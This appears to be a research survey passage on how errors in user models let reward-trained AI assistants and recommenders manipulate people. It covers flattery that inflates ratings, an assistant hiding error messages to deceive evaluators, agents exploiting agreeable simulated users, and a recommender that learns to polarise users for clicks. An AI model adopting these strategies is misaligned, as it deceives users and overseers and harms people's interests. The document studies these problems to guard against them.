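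On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones. Their ratings of helpfulness differed by only 0.2 points, which was not significant. A developer might therefore block much of the unapproved influence of relationship-seeking by asking about helpfulness instead of likeability. The gap in engagingness fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, so a user model fitted to first conversations would soon be out of date.

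Developers also need a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. In Naveed and Fain's email study, a language model graded each draft against a standard rubric without knowing which assistant had given the feedback. In the landlord case, developers could check whether the deposit was refunded. Mood is harder to measure because asking about it can change how it affects the user's answers, as the question about the weather seemed to do in the 1983 telephone survey.

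### Two fitted models of AI users

Most path models of AI users come from questionnaires. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined asking a shop's AI representative about a late order. Each read a script in which it either chatted about the flu season first or went straight to the order. In the experiment that tested the route with satisfaction ratings, which had 387 participants, small talk lowered satisfaction from 5.90 to 5.27 on a seven-point scale. Participants saw one script at random, so this total effect is well supported, at least for imagined conversations.

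The explanation is less certain. The fitted model estimates an effect of −0.26 along the route from small talk through surprise and then awkwardness to lower satisfaction. But surprise also affects satisfaction directly in the model, which makes it a recanting witness for that route. The estimate therefore depends on the model's linear equations being right.

It also depends on there being no hidden common causes, and the researchers randomised only the small talk. Participants reported their own surprise, awkwardness and satisfaction, so someone who disliked the script could have given bad scores for all three. Adjusting for participants' experience with AI and general attitude towards it shrank the estimate by about a third, to −0.17. Other differences between participants could shrink it further.

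Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai. They proposed that how people think of a companion shapes their feeling of having a relationship with it, that this feeling leads them to engage and confide more, and that engaging and confiding increase attachment and dependence. They tested 840 versions of this chain, using several measures for each stage, and almost all were statistically significant. They found similar patterns among 110 of these users who talked to a new chatbot once a week for up to four weeks.

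Hwang and colleagues then reversed the two middle stages, so that engaging and confiding came before the feeling of a relationship. About half of the significant chains lost their significance. They read this as partial support for their original order, but the other half were significant in both orders. Someone may confide in a companion because they feel close to it, or come to feel close to it by confiding. Neither stage was randomised, so the survey can't show which happened. A designer who approved only one of these routes would be relying on theory about which stage causes the other.

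### When the respondent is a language model

Researchers can measure the effect along one route much better in a language model's own reports, because they can change the model's internal states directly. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, gave small language models puzzles in which the correct answer followed from evidence of known reliability. A user then disagreed with the model. The disagreement was either real evidence or mere pressure, depending on the user's stated reliability. A model with 7 billion parameters changed its answer under mere pressure 77% of the time.

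Yang and Yeung copied activity from one run of the model into another to find the internal state that carried the answer. The decision flipped 95% of the time when the copied activity came from a run with the opposite answer, compared with 3% when it came from a run with the same answer. This method changes the variable between the question and the report, which no survey researcher can do so precisely in a person.

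They then ran the model on a version of the prompt that kept the evidence but removed the pressure, and fixed the internal answer in the original run at its value from this second run. This in effect blocked the route from pressure to report and left the route from evidence open. On 300 test cases, the model resisted the pressure every time, compared with 28% of the time without the intervention, and it always followed the evidence.

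To use this method, someone has to write the version without pressure, which is difficult when one sentence contains both evidence and pressure. A faster method that doesn't need the second run resisted pressure only 73% of the time. Yang and Yeung tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

Nothing carries over from one run of a model to the next, so running the same model twice also provides the crossover trial that is impossible with people. Researchers could in principle get around even a recanting witness by copying one value of an internal variable into one part of the computation and a different value into another. Farquhar and colleagues similarly note that designers of simulations can assume the independence that they can't verify in people. A developer who had a language model play the tenant could therefore compute the narrow reward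 as well as the broad one. Both rewards would describe only the simulated tenant, so the developer would still need evidence that real tenants' moods affect their ratings in the same way.

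## How errors in the model let manipulation through

Few developers will have complete evidence about real tenants, so most user models will contain errors. The harm an error causes depends partly on how the developer turns the model into a reward.

One method takes the reward from a *simulated user*. The developer enters the benefit of a reply, holds mood and belief at their baseline, and rewards the assistant with the rating that the model predicts. The other method *corrects a real rating* by subtracting the points that the model assigns to unapproved routes. Suppose the designer approves only the direct route from experience to rating. With the right equations, the corrected ratings are

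$$\text{help: } 2.8 - 0.8 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0 = 2.0$$

$$\text{flattery: } 5.9 - 0.8 \times 4.25 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0.5$$

The simulated user gives the same two numbers. The methods give different results once the model is wrong.

### A forgotten route

Suppose the designer knows about mood but never thinks of the user's opinion of the assistant. Correcting the real ratings for mood alone gives

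$$\text{help: } 2.8 - 0.8 = 2.0$$

$$\text{flattery: } 5.9 - 3.4 = 2.5$$

Flattery now gets a higher reward than help, because the reward still includes the 2 points that came through belief. A real rating includes every route by which the assistant affected the user, so the full effect of any route the designer forgets to subtract stays in the reward.

A simulated user with no belief variable pays nothing for raising belief. If the other weights are right, help still earns 2.0 and flattery 0.5. This is a strong argument for simulation, but the assistant is then learning about a tenant who doesn't exist. If the designer fits the weights to the two recorded ratings, the equation without belief becomes

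$$R = 0.75E + 1.3M$$

This predicts both ratings exactly, but it overstates how much mood matters and understates how much benefit matters, so help earns 1.5 instead of 2.0.

The false picture does more harm if real tenants act only on advice they trust. The model leaves out the tenant's opinion of the assistant, and the simulated tenant acts on any sound advice. The assistant then has no reason to learn to cite the law or show its reasoning, and real tenants may ignore what it tells them.

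### Subtracting too little or too much

The designer may know about both routes and still get a weight wrong. If the designer subtracts $w$ points for each point of mood and handles belief correctly, help earns $2.8 - w$ and flattery earns $3.9 - 4.25w$. Flattery earns more whenever $w$ is below about 0.34, as it would be if the designer took the near-zero effect in the large weather surveys as $w$.

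Subtracting too much is also unsafe. With $w = 0.9$, plain help earns 1.9, but chilly help, in which a curt remark cancels the lift in mood, earns 2.0, so the assistant gains by keeping people from cheering up. A corrected rating avoids incentives to raise or suppress mood only if the weight is exactly right. With a simulated user whose mood stays at the baseline, the assistant has no reason to push mood either way, whatever the weight.

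### A measure of benefit that picks up mood

The simulated user needs a figure for how much a reply benefited someone, and that figure has to come from real people. Suppose the app asks "How useful was this?" and the answer picks up half of the user's mood as well as the benefit. The rewards become

$$\text{help: } 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$$

$$\text{flattery: } 0.5 + 0.5 \times 4.25 = 2.625$$

In the simulation, compliments cannot affect the rating through mood, but they still raise the reward through the number that should record only benefit. The ranking changes once the question picks up more than about 46% of mood.

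Evidence is mixed on how much different kinds of influence affect the answers to such questions. A relationship-seeking manner hardly changed helpfulness ratings in Kirk and colleagues' study, but endorsement raised quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A designer who relies on such a question would have to test it against each kind of influence.

### A baseline that the assistant can move

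A baseline can also let manipulation through if the assistant's own earlier behaviour sets it.

Suppose the developer measures the user's opinion of the assistant at the start of each conversation, holds it there in the simulation, and trains on the total reward from two conversations. Flattery in the first conversation raises belief to 4, where it stays. Help in the second conversation then earns $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$, and the totals are

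$$\text{flattery, then help: } 0.5 + 4 = 4.5$$

$$\text{help twice: } 2 + 2 = 4$$

The assistant gains nothing by raising belief within either conversation, but it does best over both if it opens with flattery. This breaks Farquhar and colleagues' rule that the filled-in value must not depend on anything the action affects. The developer could subtract the rating the assistant would have earned if it had started from the same point and done nothing. That removes the extra 2 points here, but it wouldn't be enough if trust also made later advice more effective.

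A model can also go out of date without any manipulation. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses an algorithm that starts with a correct estimate of how a person weighs information, but the estimate becomes inaccurate as the person learns. Likewise, a tenant who has used an assistant for months may have learned to discount its compliments, or to rely on the assistant more.

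### Training finds the errors

A small error can seem harmless when a developer compares only two replies. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.7 for mood instead of 0.8. Help earns 2.1. If flattery raises both mood and belief by $k$, it earns

$$0.525 + 0.1k$$

At the original $k = 4$ this is 0.925, well below help, but it exceeds 2.1 once $k$ passes about 16. Real star ratings have a maximum, which limits this effect, but training will keep increasing the flattery as long as that raises the reward.

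Random errors also matter when the assistant has many replies to choose from. Suppose all the replies are equally good and the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the model will overrate the reply with the highest predicted rating by about 0.8 points if there are 10 replies, and by about 1.6 if there are 1,000. Training therefore tends to select replies that the model overrates, which may be one reason why Carroll and colleagues' learned model overrated the recommender trained inside it by so much.

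Recent experiments show this with language models playing the user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares two versions of one simulated user, which differed only in how varied their replies were. An agent trained with the predictable version earned higher rewards sooner but got worse on a separate benchmark, while the agent trained with the varied version maintained its performance. The paper attributes this to the first agent finding ways to phrase questions that reliably drew favourable responses from that particular simulator.

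In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model as assistants, changing only the simulated user, and then tested the assistants on people. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on what real users had typed to chatbots. Other language models judged each conversation and supplied the reward.

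Training with the role-playing user raised the reward, but in a study with 283 participants, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the user based on real messages won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one. Using a larger model to simulate the user produced a better assistant only when the simulated user was based on real messages. Data from real people therefore seems to matter more than a more capable simulator.

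The role-playing users may be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information, complained less when things went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can learn to win approval by exploiting a simulated user's tendency to agree with it, instead of completing the task.

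### How much damage a small error can do

Most of the mathematical results concern the related problem of inferring what people value from what they choose. A star rating is also a choice, and to learn from it the designer has to make an assumption about how people choose. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how wrong the inferred values can be when that assumption is slightly wrong.

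They proved that a small error in the model can still produce a large error in the inferred values. For any assumed model, any set of observed choices from a continuous range, and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that margin in every situation, but whose true values are far from the inferred ones. The squared error is more than half of the largest that the range of possible values allows.

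The proof makes the person unusual only at the exact choices in the data. In one illustration, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. People with low values of a parameter usually prefer low numbers, but those with extremely low values are also strongly drawn to one narrow band of high numbers. The band can be so narrow that the model is almost right about everyone. But if the one recorded choice falls inside the band, the model infers a high value when the true value is extremely low.

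Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and they also proved a reassuring result:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \leq \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the person's true values and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred ones. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour, averaged over the situations the person meets. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on values. If $D = 0.1$, the squared error is at most 0.2 when $c = 1$ but could be as much as 20 when $c = 0.01$.

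The bound requires *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as someone values a thing more, an option that has lost appeal must not regain it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improved. Scale norming could break this condition for ratings. A user whose life gets better might move from 8 to 9, then stretch the scale and go back to 8.

In simulations with several artificial biases, the error in the inferred values fell as the model improved. The same happened with a model of 10 people's attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves another encouraging result. When people are slightly mistaken about their goal, or act more or less randomly than the model assumes, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as their own mistaken reward.

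The type of error may matter more than its size. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. They found that treating a biased person as merely inconsistent could lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour. Assuming the right kind of bias gave better results, even when its assumed strength was wrong. The working example behaves similarly when the amount of flattery is fixed. Help still scores higher than flattery under many wrong weights for mood, but it scores lower if the designer leaves out belief.

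None of these results shows that training with a nearly correct model is safe. Hong and colleagues limit the error in the inferred values, but this does not limit the harm from acting on them, because in some environments a small error in values leads to large losses. Training pushes an assistant towards the behaviour that earns the most reward, which may be behaviour for which a small error causes a large loss.

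### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A user's beliefs affect the rating even if the assistant never tries to change how the user feels. The tenant sees a confident reply but not whether the assistant checked the law. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies feedback from people who see only part of what an AI system did. They rate what they believe happened, but standard training treats the rating as a judgement of what did happen.

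Lang and colleagues proved that if this leads training to a worse policy than the best one, the policy has at least one of two faults, assuming the same events always look the same to the evaluator. *Deceptive inflation* means earning a higher score while increasing how much evaluators overestimate the system. In their example, a software assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation. *Overjustification* means giving up real value so that evaluators underestimate the system less. A doctoral student does this by spending an entire hour-long meeting with an adviser describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

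The remedy they examine is to model the evaluator's beliefs and credit each rating to what the evaluator thought they were rating. This isn't always enough. Suppose a checked answer is worth $v_1$ to the tenant and a guess is worth $v_2$, and the tenant thinks each is equally likely. The rating then reveals only the average of the two values. A rating of 1 fits $v_1 = 2$ and $v_2 = 0$, but it also fits $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 2$, and using the second pair would reward guessing.

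Now suppose the tenant thinks that a checked answer has probability $0.5 + d$ after a reply with citations and $0.5 - d$ after one without. The ratings then differ by $2d(v_1 - v_2)$, so a designer who knows $d$ can work out both values. If the true $d$ is 0.4 and the designer assumes 0.45, the inferred gap between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is 11% too small. If the true $d$ is 0.05 and the designer assumes 0.1, the inferred gap is half the true gap. If the designer instead assumes $d = 0$, which is an error of the same size, the values can't be recovered.

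Lang and colleagues proved in their robustness theorem that when the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief model causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. But the constant of proportionality can become very large when the feedback is nearly ambiguous. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, standard training never found the best policy. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the tests, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth test, the agent kept hiding errors.

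Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, reduce how much the designer has to know. They represent a belief as a list of features the person thinks are present, such as "simple" or "valid" in a piece of code. In one example, the evaluator never notices a security flaw, so the feedback doesn't show how much they would mind one, and a reward that favours security flaws fits this feedback perfectly. Feedback on one piece of code where the evaluator does notice a flaw rules that reward out, provided the designer knows which flaws the evaluator noticed.

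Lang and Forré also proved that the designer can use a more flexible model in place of the true one, provided that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and that the feedback still leaves only one answer. Making the model more flexible helps meet the first condition but can make the second harder to meet, because a more flexible model allows at least as many explanations of the same feedback. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large language models, but have not tested this.

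Collecting more ratings doesn't repair a wrong model of hidden states. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a system that has to infer a user's beliefs and feelings from text and clicks, using a learned model, before it can interpret the user's preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their limit on the error in the learned reward has the form

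$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons people make and $\varepsilon$ is the error in the inferred hidden states. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit falls from 0.2 after 100 comparisons to 0.11 after 10,000, and it never goes below 0.1. This is an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller.

The result also requires the past's effect on users' hidden states to fade fairly quickly, which seems more plausible for mood than for a settled opinion of an assistant. It covers only conversations that have already taken place. Zolnouri and Cayci leave open what happens when errors in the model change the system's behaviour, and therefore later conversations, as they would in training.

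### Answers the user never considered

A designer can also be wrong about which answers a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper bag next to it. A robot that assumes they saw both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

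Something similar could happen with star ratings. A user who finds low scores rude may consider only four or five stars, so four is their worst rating. A model that assumes they were choosing among all five ratings will treat a four as mild approval.

Freedman and colleagues sorted a robot's mistakes about which options a person has into five classes, and simulated each in a game of crossing a grid with patches of lava. In the most harmful class, the best option was one that only the robot thought was available, and the person had other options that the robot didn't know about. The average loss was 2.06 points, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list also included everything the person could do. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what they wanted. Freedman and colleagues therefore advise designers to assume too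 many options instead of too few.

Later work has defined this problem more precisely but has not solved it. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) examines choices by people who notice or remember alternatives that the data do not record. It finds conditions under which their preferences can still be recovered, although in the worst case only some of the recorded choices are useful. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) assumes that the designer knows every option but acknowledges that real records may miss some. It suggests adding "none of these" to the list. For ratings, this option would cover users who close the app without giving a rating.

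### Training against several models

A designer who doubts the causal graph can write down several and reward a reply only for what it earns under the least favourable one. For corrected ratings, three graphs give these rewards:

| Routes subtracted | Help | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Mood only | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Belief only | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mood and belief | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Lowest of the three | 2.0 | 0.5 |
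| Average of the three | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Flattery earns more than help under two of the graphs and slightly more on average, but help earns much more when only the lowest reward counts. The method depends on the third graph being on the list. Without it, flattery's lowest reward would be 2.5 and help's 2.0. Adding more graphs guards against more mistakes, but each one may also reduce the credit for real help.

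A *penalty for uncertainty* is less strict. The designer averages the rewards and subtracts an amount based on how much the models disagree. If the penalty is half the gap between the highest and lowest reward, the result is 1.87 for help and 0.60 for flattery.

The penalty fails when all the models share a mistake. Suppose every model leaves out belief and they differ only in subtracting 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 for mood. Flattery then earns about 2.08 after the penalty and help earns 1.9. Models learned from the same records are especially likely to share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

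Testing an assistant with simulated users it wasn't trained with can reveal some overfitting. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the simulator based on real messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with the role-playing users. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that agents trained with a simulator built from human conversations and realistic user behaviour beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine user models kept out of training. But those nine were also models, and could all be wrong about people in the same ways.

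### Finding the error that would change the answer

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how wrong the model must be to change the ranking of actions. With corrected ratings and $k = 4$, flattery overtakes help if the designer subtracts less than 0.34 for mood, where the true figure is 0.8, or less than 0.125 for belief, where the true figure is 0.5, so the margins for error look comfortable.

They are misleading if the designer checks one error at a time. Subtracting 0.5 for mood is safe if the figure for belief is right, and subtracting 0.2 for belief is safe if the figure for mood is right. With both errors together, the rewards are

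$$\text{help: } 2.8 - 0.5 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 0 = 2.3$$

$$\text{flattery: } 5.9 - 0.5 \times 4.25 - 0.2 \times 4 = 2.975$$

The margins also shrink as the assistant learns to flatter more, so the designer would have to repeat the analysis on the replies that training produces. Even then, sensitivity analysis covers only the errors that someone thought to include.

### Checking with measures kept out of training

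An audit can catch mistakes that nobody anticipated, because it measures the result without relying on the user model. In the tenant's case, a developer could check how many users recovered their deposits, or ask independent housing lawyers to review a sample of replies. If the training reward rises and these measures don't, the assistant has probably found a leak, even if the audit doesn't identify the route.

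The measures have to be separate from the reward. Suh and colleagues used different language models as judges for training and testing, because an assistant can learn a particular judge's preferences. They then checked the results with people, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends for any claim about real users. An audit that asked users how satisfied they were would miss much of the problem, since flattery also raises reported satisfaction.

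Repeated use gradually turns an audit into part of training. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the one with the best audit score is selecting for whatever raises that score, including errors. If all ten versions are equally good, the winner's score will be too high by about one and a half standard errors on average. The developer can get a fairer estimate by testing the chosen version again on new users, with a measure that wasn't used to choose it.

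## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems have been learning from people's responses for much longer than AI assistants have. They seldom collect ratings and instead treat a click, a like or a reply as the user's report. A designer would usually want the system to earn clicks by finding what users like, not by changing it. In simulations, researchers can observe every step from recommendation to click, but they have to specify how users change. Studies of real users don't require those assumptions, but real users' preferences and moods are much harder to observe.

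### Incentives that a change of training can reveal

A recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can earn more reward by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads a system to do the second. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

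One test is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent 0.5 points now and earns it 1 extra point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step and one that always defects gets −0.5, but an agent trained only on its immediate reward should still defect. If it cooperates, training has led it to increase its later rewards by influencing future steps.

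With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. When the researchers added *population-based training*, which regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, many agents learned to cooperate, even though the rewards were the same. Q-learning, a standard method, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without this replacement, although only from specially chosen starting conditions. It tended to repeat its last move, so it credited cooperation with benefits that came from cooperating the step before.

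Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which they call *context swapping*, is to move agents between environments. This reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, though in some runs with only ten agents, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender, writing by hand the rules for how its users' interests and loyalty change. The rules draw on two ideas from psychology: repetition makes claims more believable, and people seek out what suits them. Farquhar and colleagues later used this simulation to test path-specific objectives.

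Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Higher accuracy alone did not explain the extra change, because among equally accurate recommenders, those trained this way changed interests more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Context swapping did not solve the problem, and Krueger and colleagues think it is poorly suited to this setting because the groups of users diverge and then need different recommendations.

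Krueger and colleagues emphasise that their users change "by construction". But a different training procedure, with the same measure of success, made the change larger, and they did not write that result into the rules.

### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew a causal diagram for recommenders that learn from clicks over a long period. It includes a hidden variable $\theta$ for the user's opinions and interests. They justify $\theta$ with an example of two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but the students will respond differently to an article about national politics. Recommendations can also change $\theta$, which opens the path

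$$A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to \text{later clicks} \to \text{reward}$$

This path allows a control incentive on the user's opinions. *User tampering* is learnable if the system can gain reward by using the path. A trained system exploits it if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would make after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

Their simulation has five users, who each receive 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Articles from the opposing side make left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance.

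With these numbers, the recommender can get more clicks by polarising users. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lowers expected clicks by 0.3. If seven such articles raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to 75%, the recommender would lose 2.1 expected clicks on those seven and gain 5.25 over the next 15 articles.

A recommender trained with Q-learning learned this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on, the second quarter showing mostly the other side's articles, and the remaining half showing the user's own side. It used the same strategy on left-wing and right-wing users it had not been trained on. It did not use it to polarise the centrist, whose preferences it could not shift.

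Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote the polarisation rule by hand. They based it on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan, but they describe it as greatly simplified. They also found that a crude alternative, which recommends ten articles at random and then stays with the most successful source, earned rewards similar to the recommender's. This suggests that the recommender gained little by tampering, but the comparison is imperfect. Ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, so the alternative polarises people somewhat by accident.

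Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that freezing the preference model is an easy solution. A user who became interested in politics on their own would still be shown very little political content, because the model would reflect their old preferences.

### More clicks on fewer favourites

A rise in clicks could mean that a recommender understands its users better or that it influences them more. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations. They first showed each simulated user every item on its own, recorded the chance of a click, and treated the items with the highest chances as that user's initial favourites. They count it as manipulation if a recommender then gets more clicks but a smaller share of them goes to those favourites.

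Two of the four simulations used hand-written users. One of these users compares forms of transport and is susceptible to the *decoy effect*. Adding an option that is slower and more expensive than the cheap one makes the cheap one look better, even if the user would prefer a faster option when shown each one separately.

The other two simulations used neural networks trained on records of real clicks. One used clicks on search results, and the other used clicks on items offered in online games. The last column below is approximate because it is the average click rate multiplied by the average share of clicks on favourites.

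| Simulation | How the system ranks items | Clicks per 1,000 items | Share on favourites | Clicks on favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | By initial preference | 196 | 84% | 164 |
| Search | For the most clicks | 232 | 55% | 128 |
| Search | Learned, scoring items separately | 201 | 75% | 150 |
| Search | Learned, considering the whole list | 203 | 73% | 148 |
| Games | By initial preference | 438 | 100% | 437 |
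| Games | For the most clicks | 552 | 57% | 313 |
| Games | Learned, ignoring recent clicks | 457 | 69% | 318 |
| Games | Learned, using recent clicks | 495 | 61% | 302 |

In the search simulation, ranking for clicks produced 36 more clicks than ranking by initial preference, but about 36 fewer clicks on favourites. A company that looked only at the click rate would not see the drop in clicks on favourites.

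Zhu and colleagues conclude that recommenders can heavily manipulate real users, but their experiments used neural networks in place of real users. The researchers also put manipulation into the training data. Half of the records for the search systems in the table came from a policy that tried every order and chose the one with the most expected clicks. The game systems learned entirely from records produced by a policy trained to maximise clicks. When most of the game records came from ranking by initial preference instead, the systems that used recent clicks were less manipulative than the others.

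The definition of manipulation is also very broad, covering any change in preferences that earns the platform more clicks, whatever caused it. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender and then clicks on fewer of their old favourites would count as manipulated. Zhu and colleagues accept this because they want to measure the change without judging anyone's motives.

### What engagement ranking selects

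Real users' clicks depend on more than their preferences. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) describes two experiments in which 166 and 204 people chose articles from randomly ordered lists. The second experiment also displayed randomly assigned counts of likes and shares. An article's political stance, its position and its visible likes each helped to predict what people selected. A user model that attributed every click to the reader's interests would therefore misinterpret some clicks.

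Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined what Twitter's ranking chose for real people. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 gives these differences in standard deviations (SD):

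| Users' answers about the tweets | Engagement ranking compared with most recent |
|---|---|
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Sadness the reader felt | +0.09 |
| Anxiety the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

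The engagement ranking made users both angrier and happier, so a user model with one variable for good or bad mood would miss much of the ranking's effect. Users wanted the tweets it selected slightly more overall, but wanted the political ones less.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets per user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten tweets in this ranking made readers happier and less angry than the top ten in the engagement ranking did. They also contained less hostility, but mainly because they left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's side. Readers' opinions of the other side did not differ significantly between the two rankings. The re-ranking used tweets already collected, so it can't show how using such a feed for months would change people.

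Replies may explain part of the gap between what people want and what they see. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight match for Republicans.

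People's likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, but their replies didn't, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If everything else counted the same as a like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users who argue with posts they dislike may be shown more such posts, but have not tested this causally. If they are right, the error is in how the system interprets replies, and it could arise without any change in the user's preferences.

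### What happens when researchers change the feed

To find out whether a ranking changes people's attitudes, researchers have to assign people to different rankings and wait. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this with 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election. For six months, a browser extension either left each person's feed unchanged or applied one of five new rankings, designed mainly to reduce hostility between political sides.

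On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States. The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

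Users' reported experience on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The ranking that added articles from reliable news sources reduced hostility by 0.044 SD but lowered reported experience by 0.068 SD. A developer who trained on reported experience would have rejected that ranking. A different ranking, which promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, reduced hostility by a similar amount without a significant drop in reported experience.

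The experiment measures total effects, so it can't show why the added news made people's experience worse. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have been unpleasant or may have displaced posts people valued. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the effects of changing a whole feed could be larger. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

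Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Stray and colleagues report that studies run with Meta found no effect on polarisation from restoring chronological feeds, removing reshared posts or showing fewer like-minded sources on its platforms. Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds, and found mixed effects on political opinions but none on hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues demoted polarising posts on X, which reduced that hostility by 2.1 points in ten days.

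These results support a route through momentary feelings more strongly than one through lasting attitudes. People reported feeling angrier straight after reading the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose, but months with a different feed changed attitudes only slightly or not at all. Small average effects could still hide larger changes in some users. The experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so they could not measure how a new ranking would affect what people choose to post.

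A lasting change in behaviour doesn't prove that the users themselves have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people did, the recommender learned from this and rearranged their feeds, and engagement remained different after the campaign ended. Someone looking only at clicks might have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes.

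### From simulated users to real platforms

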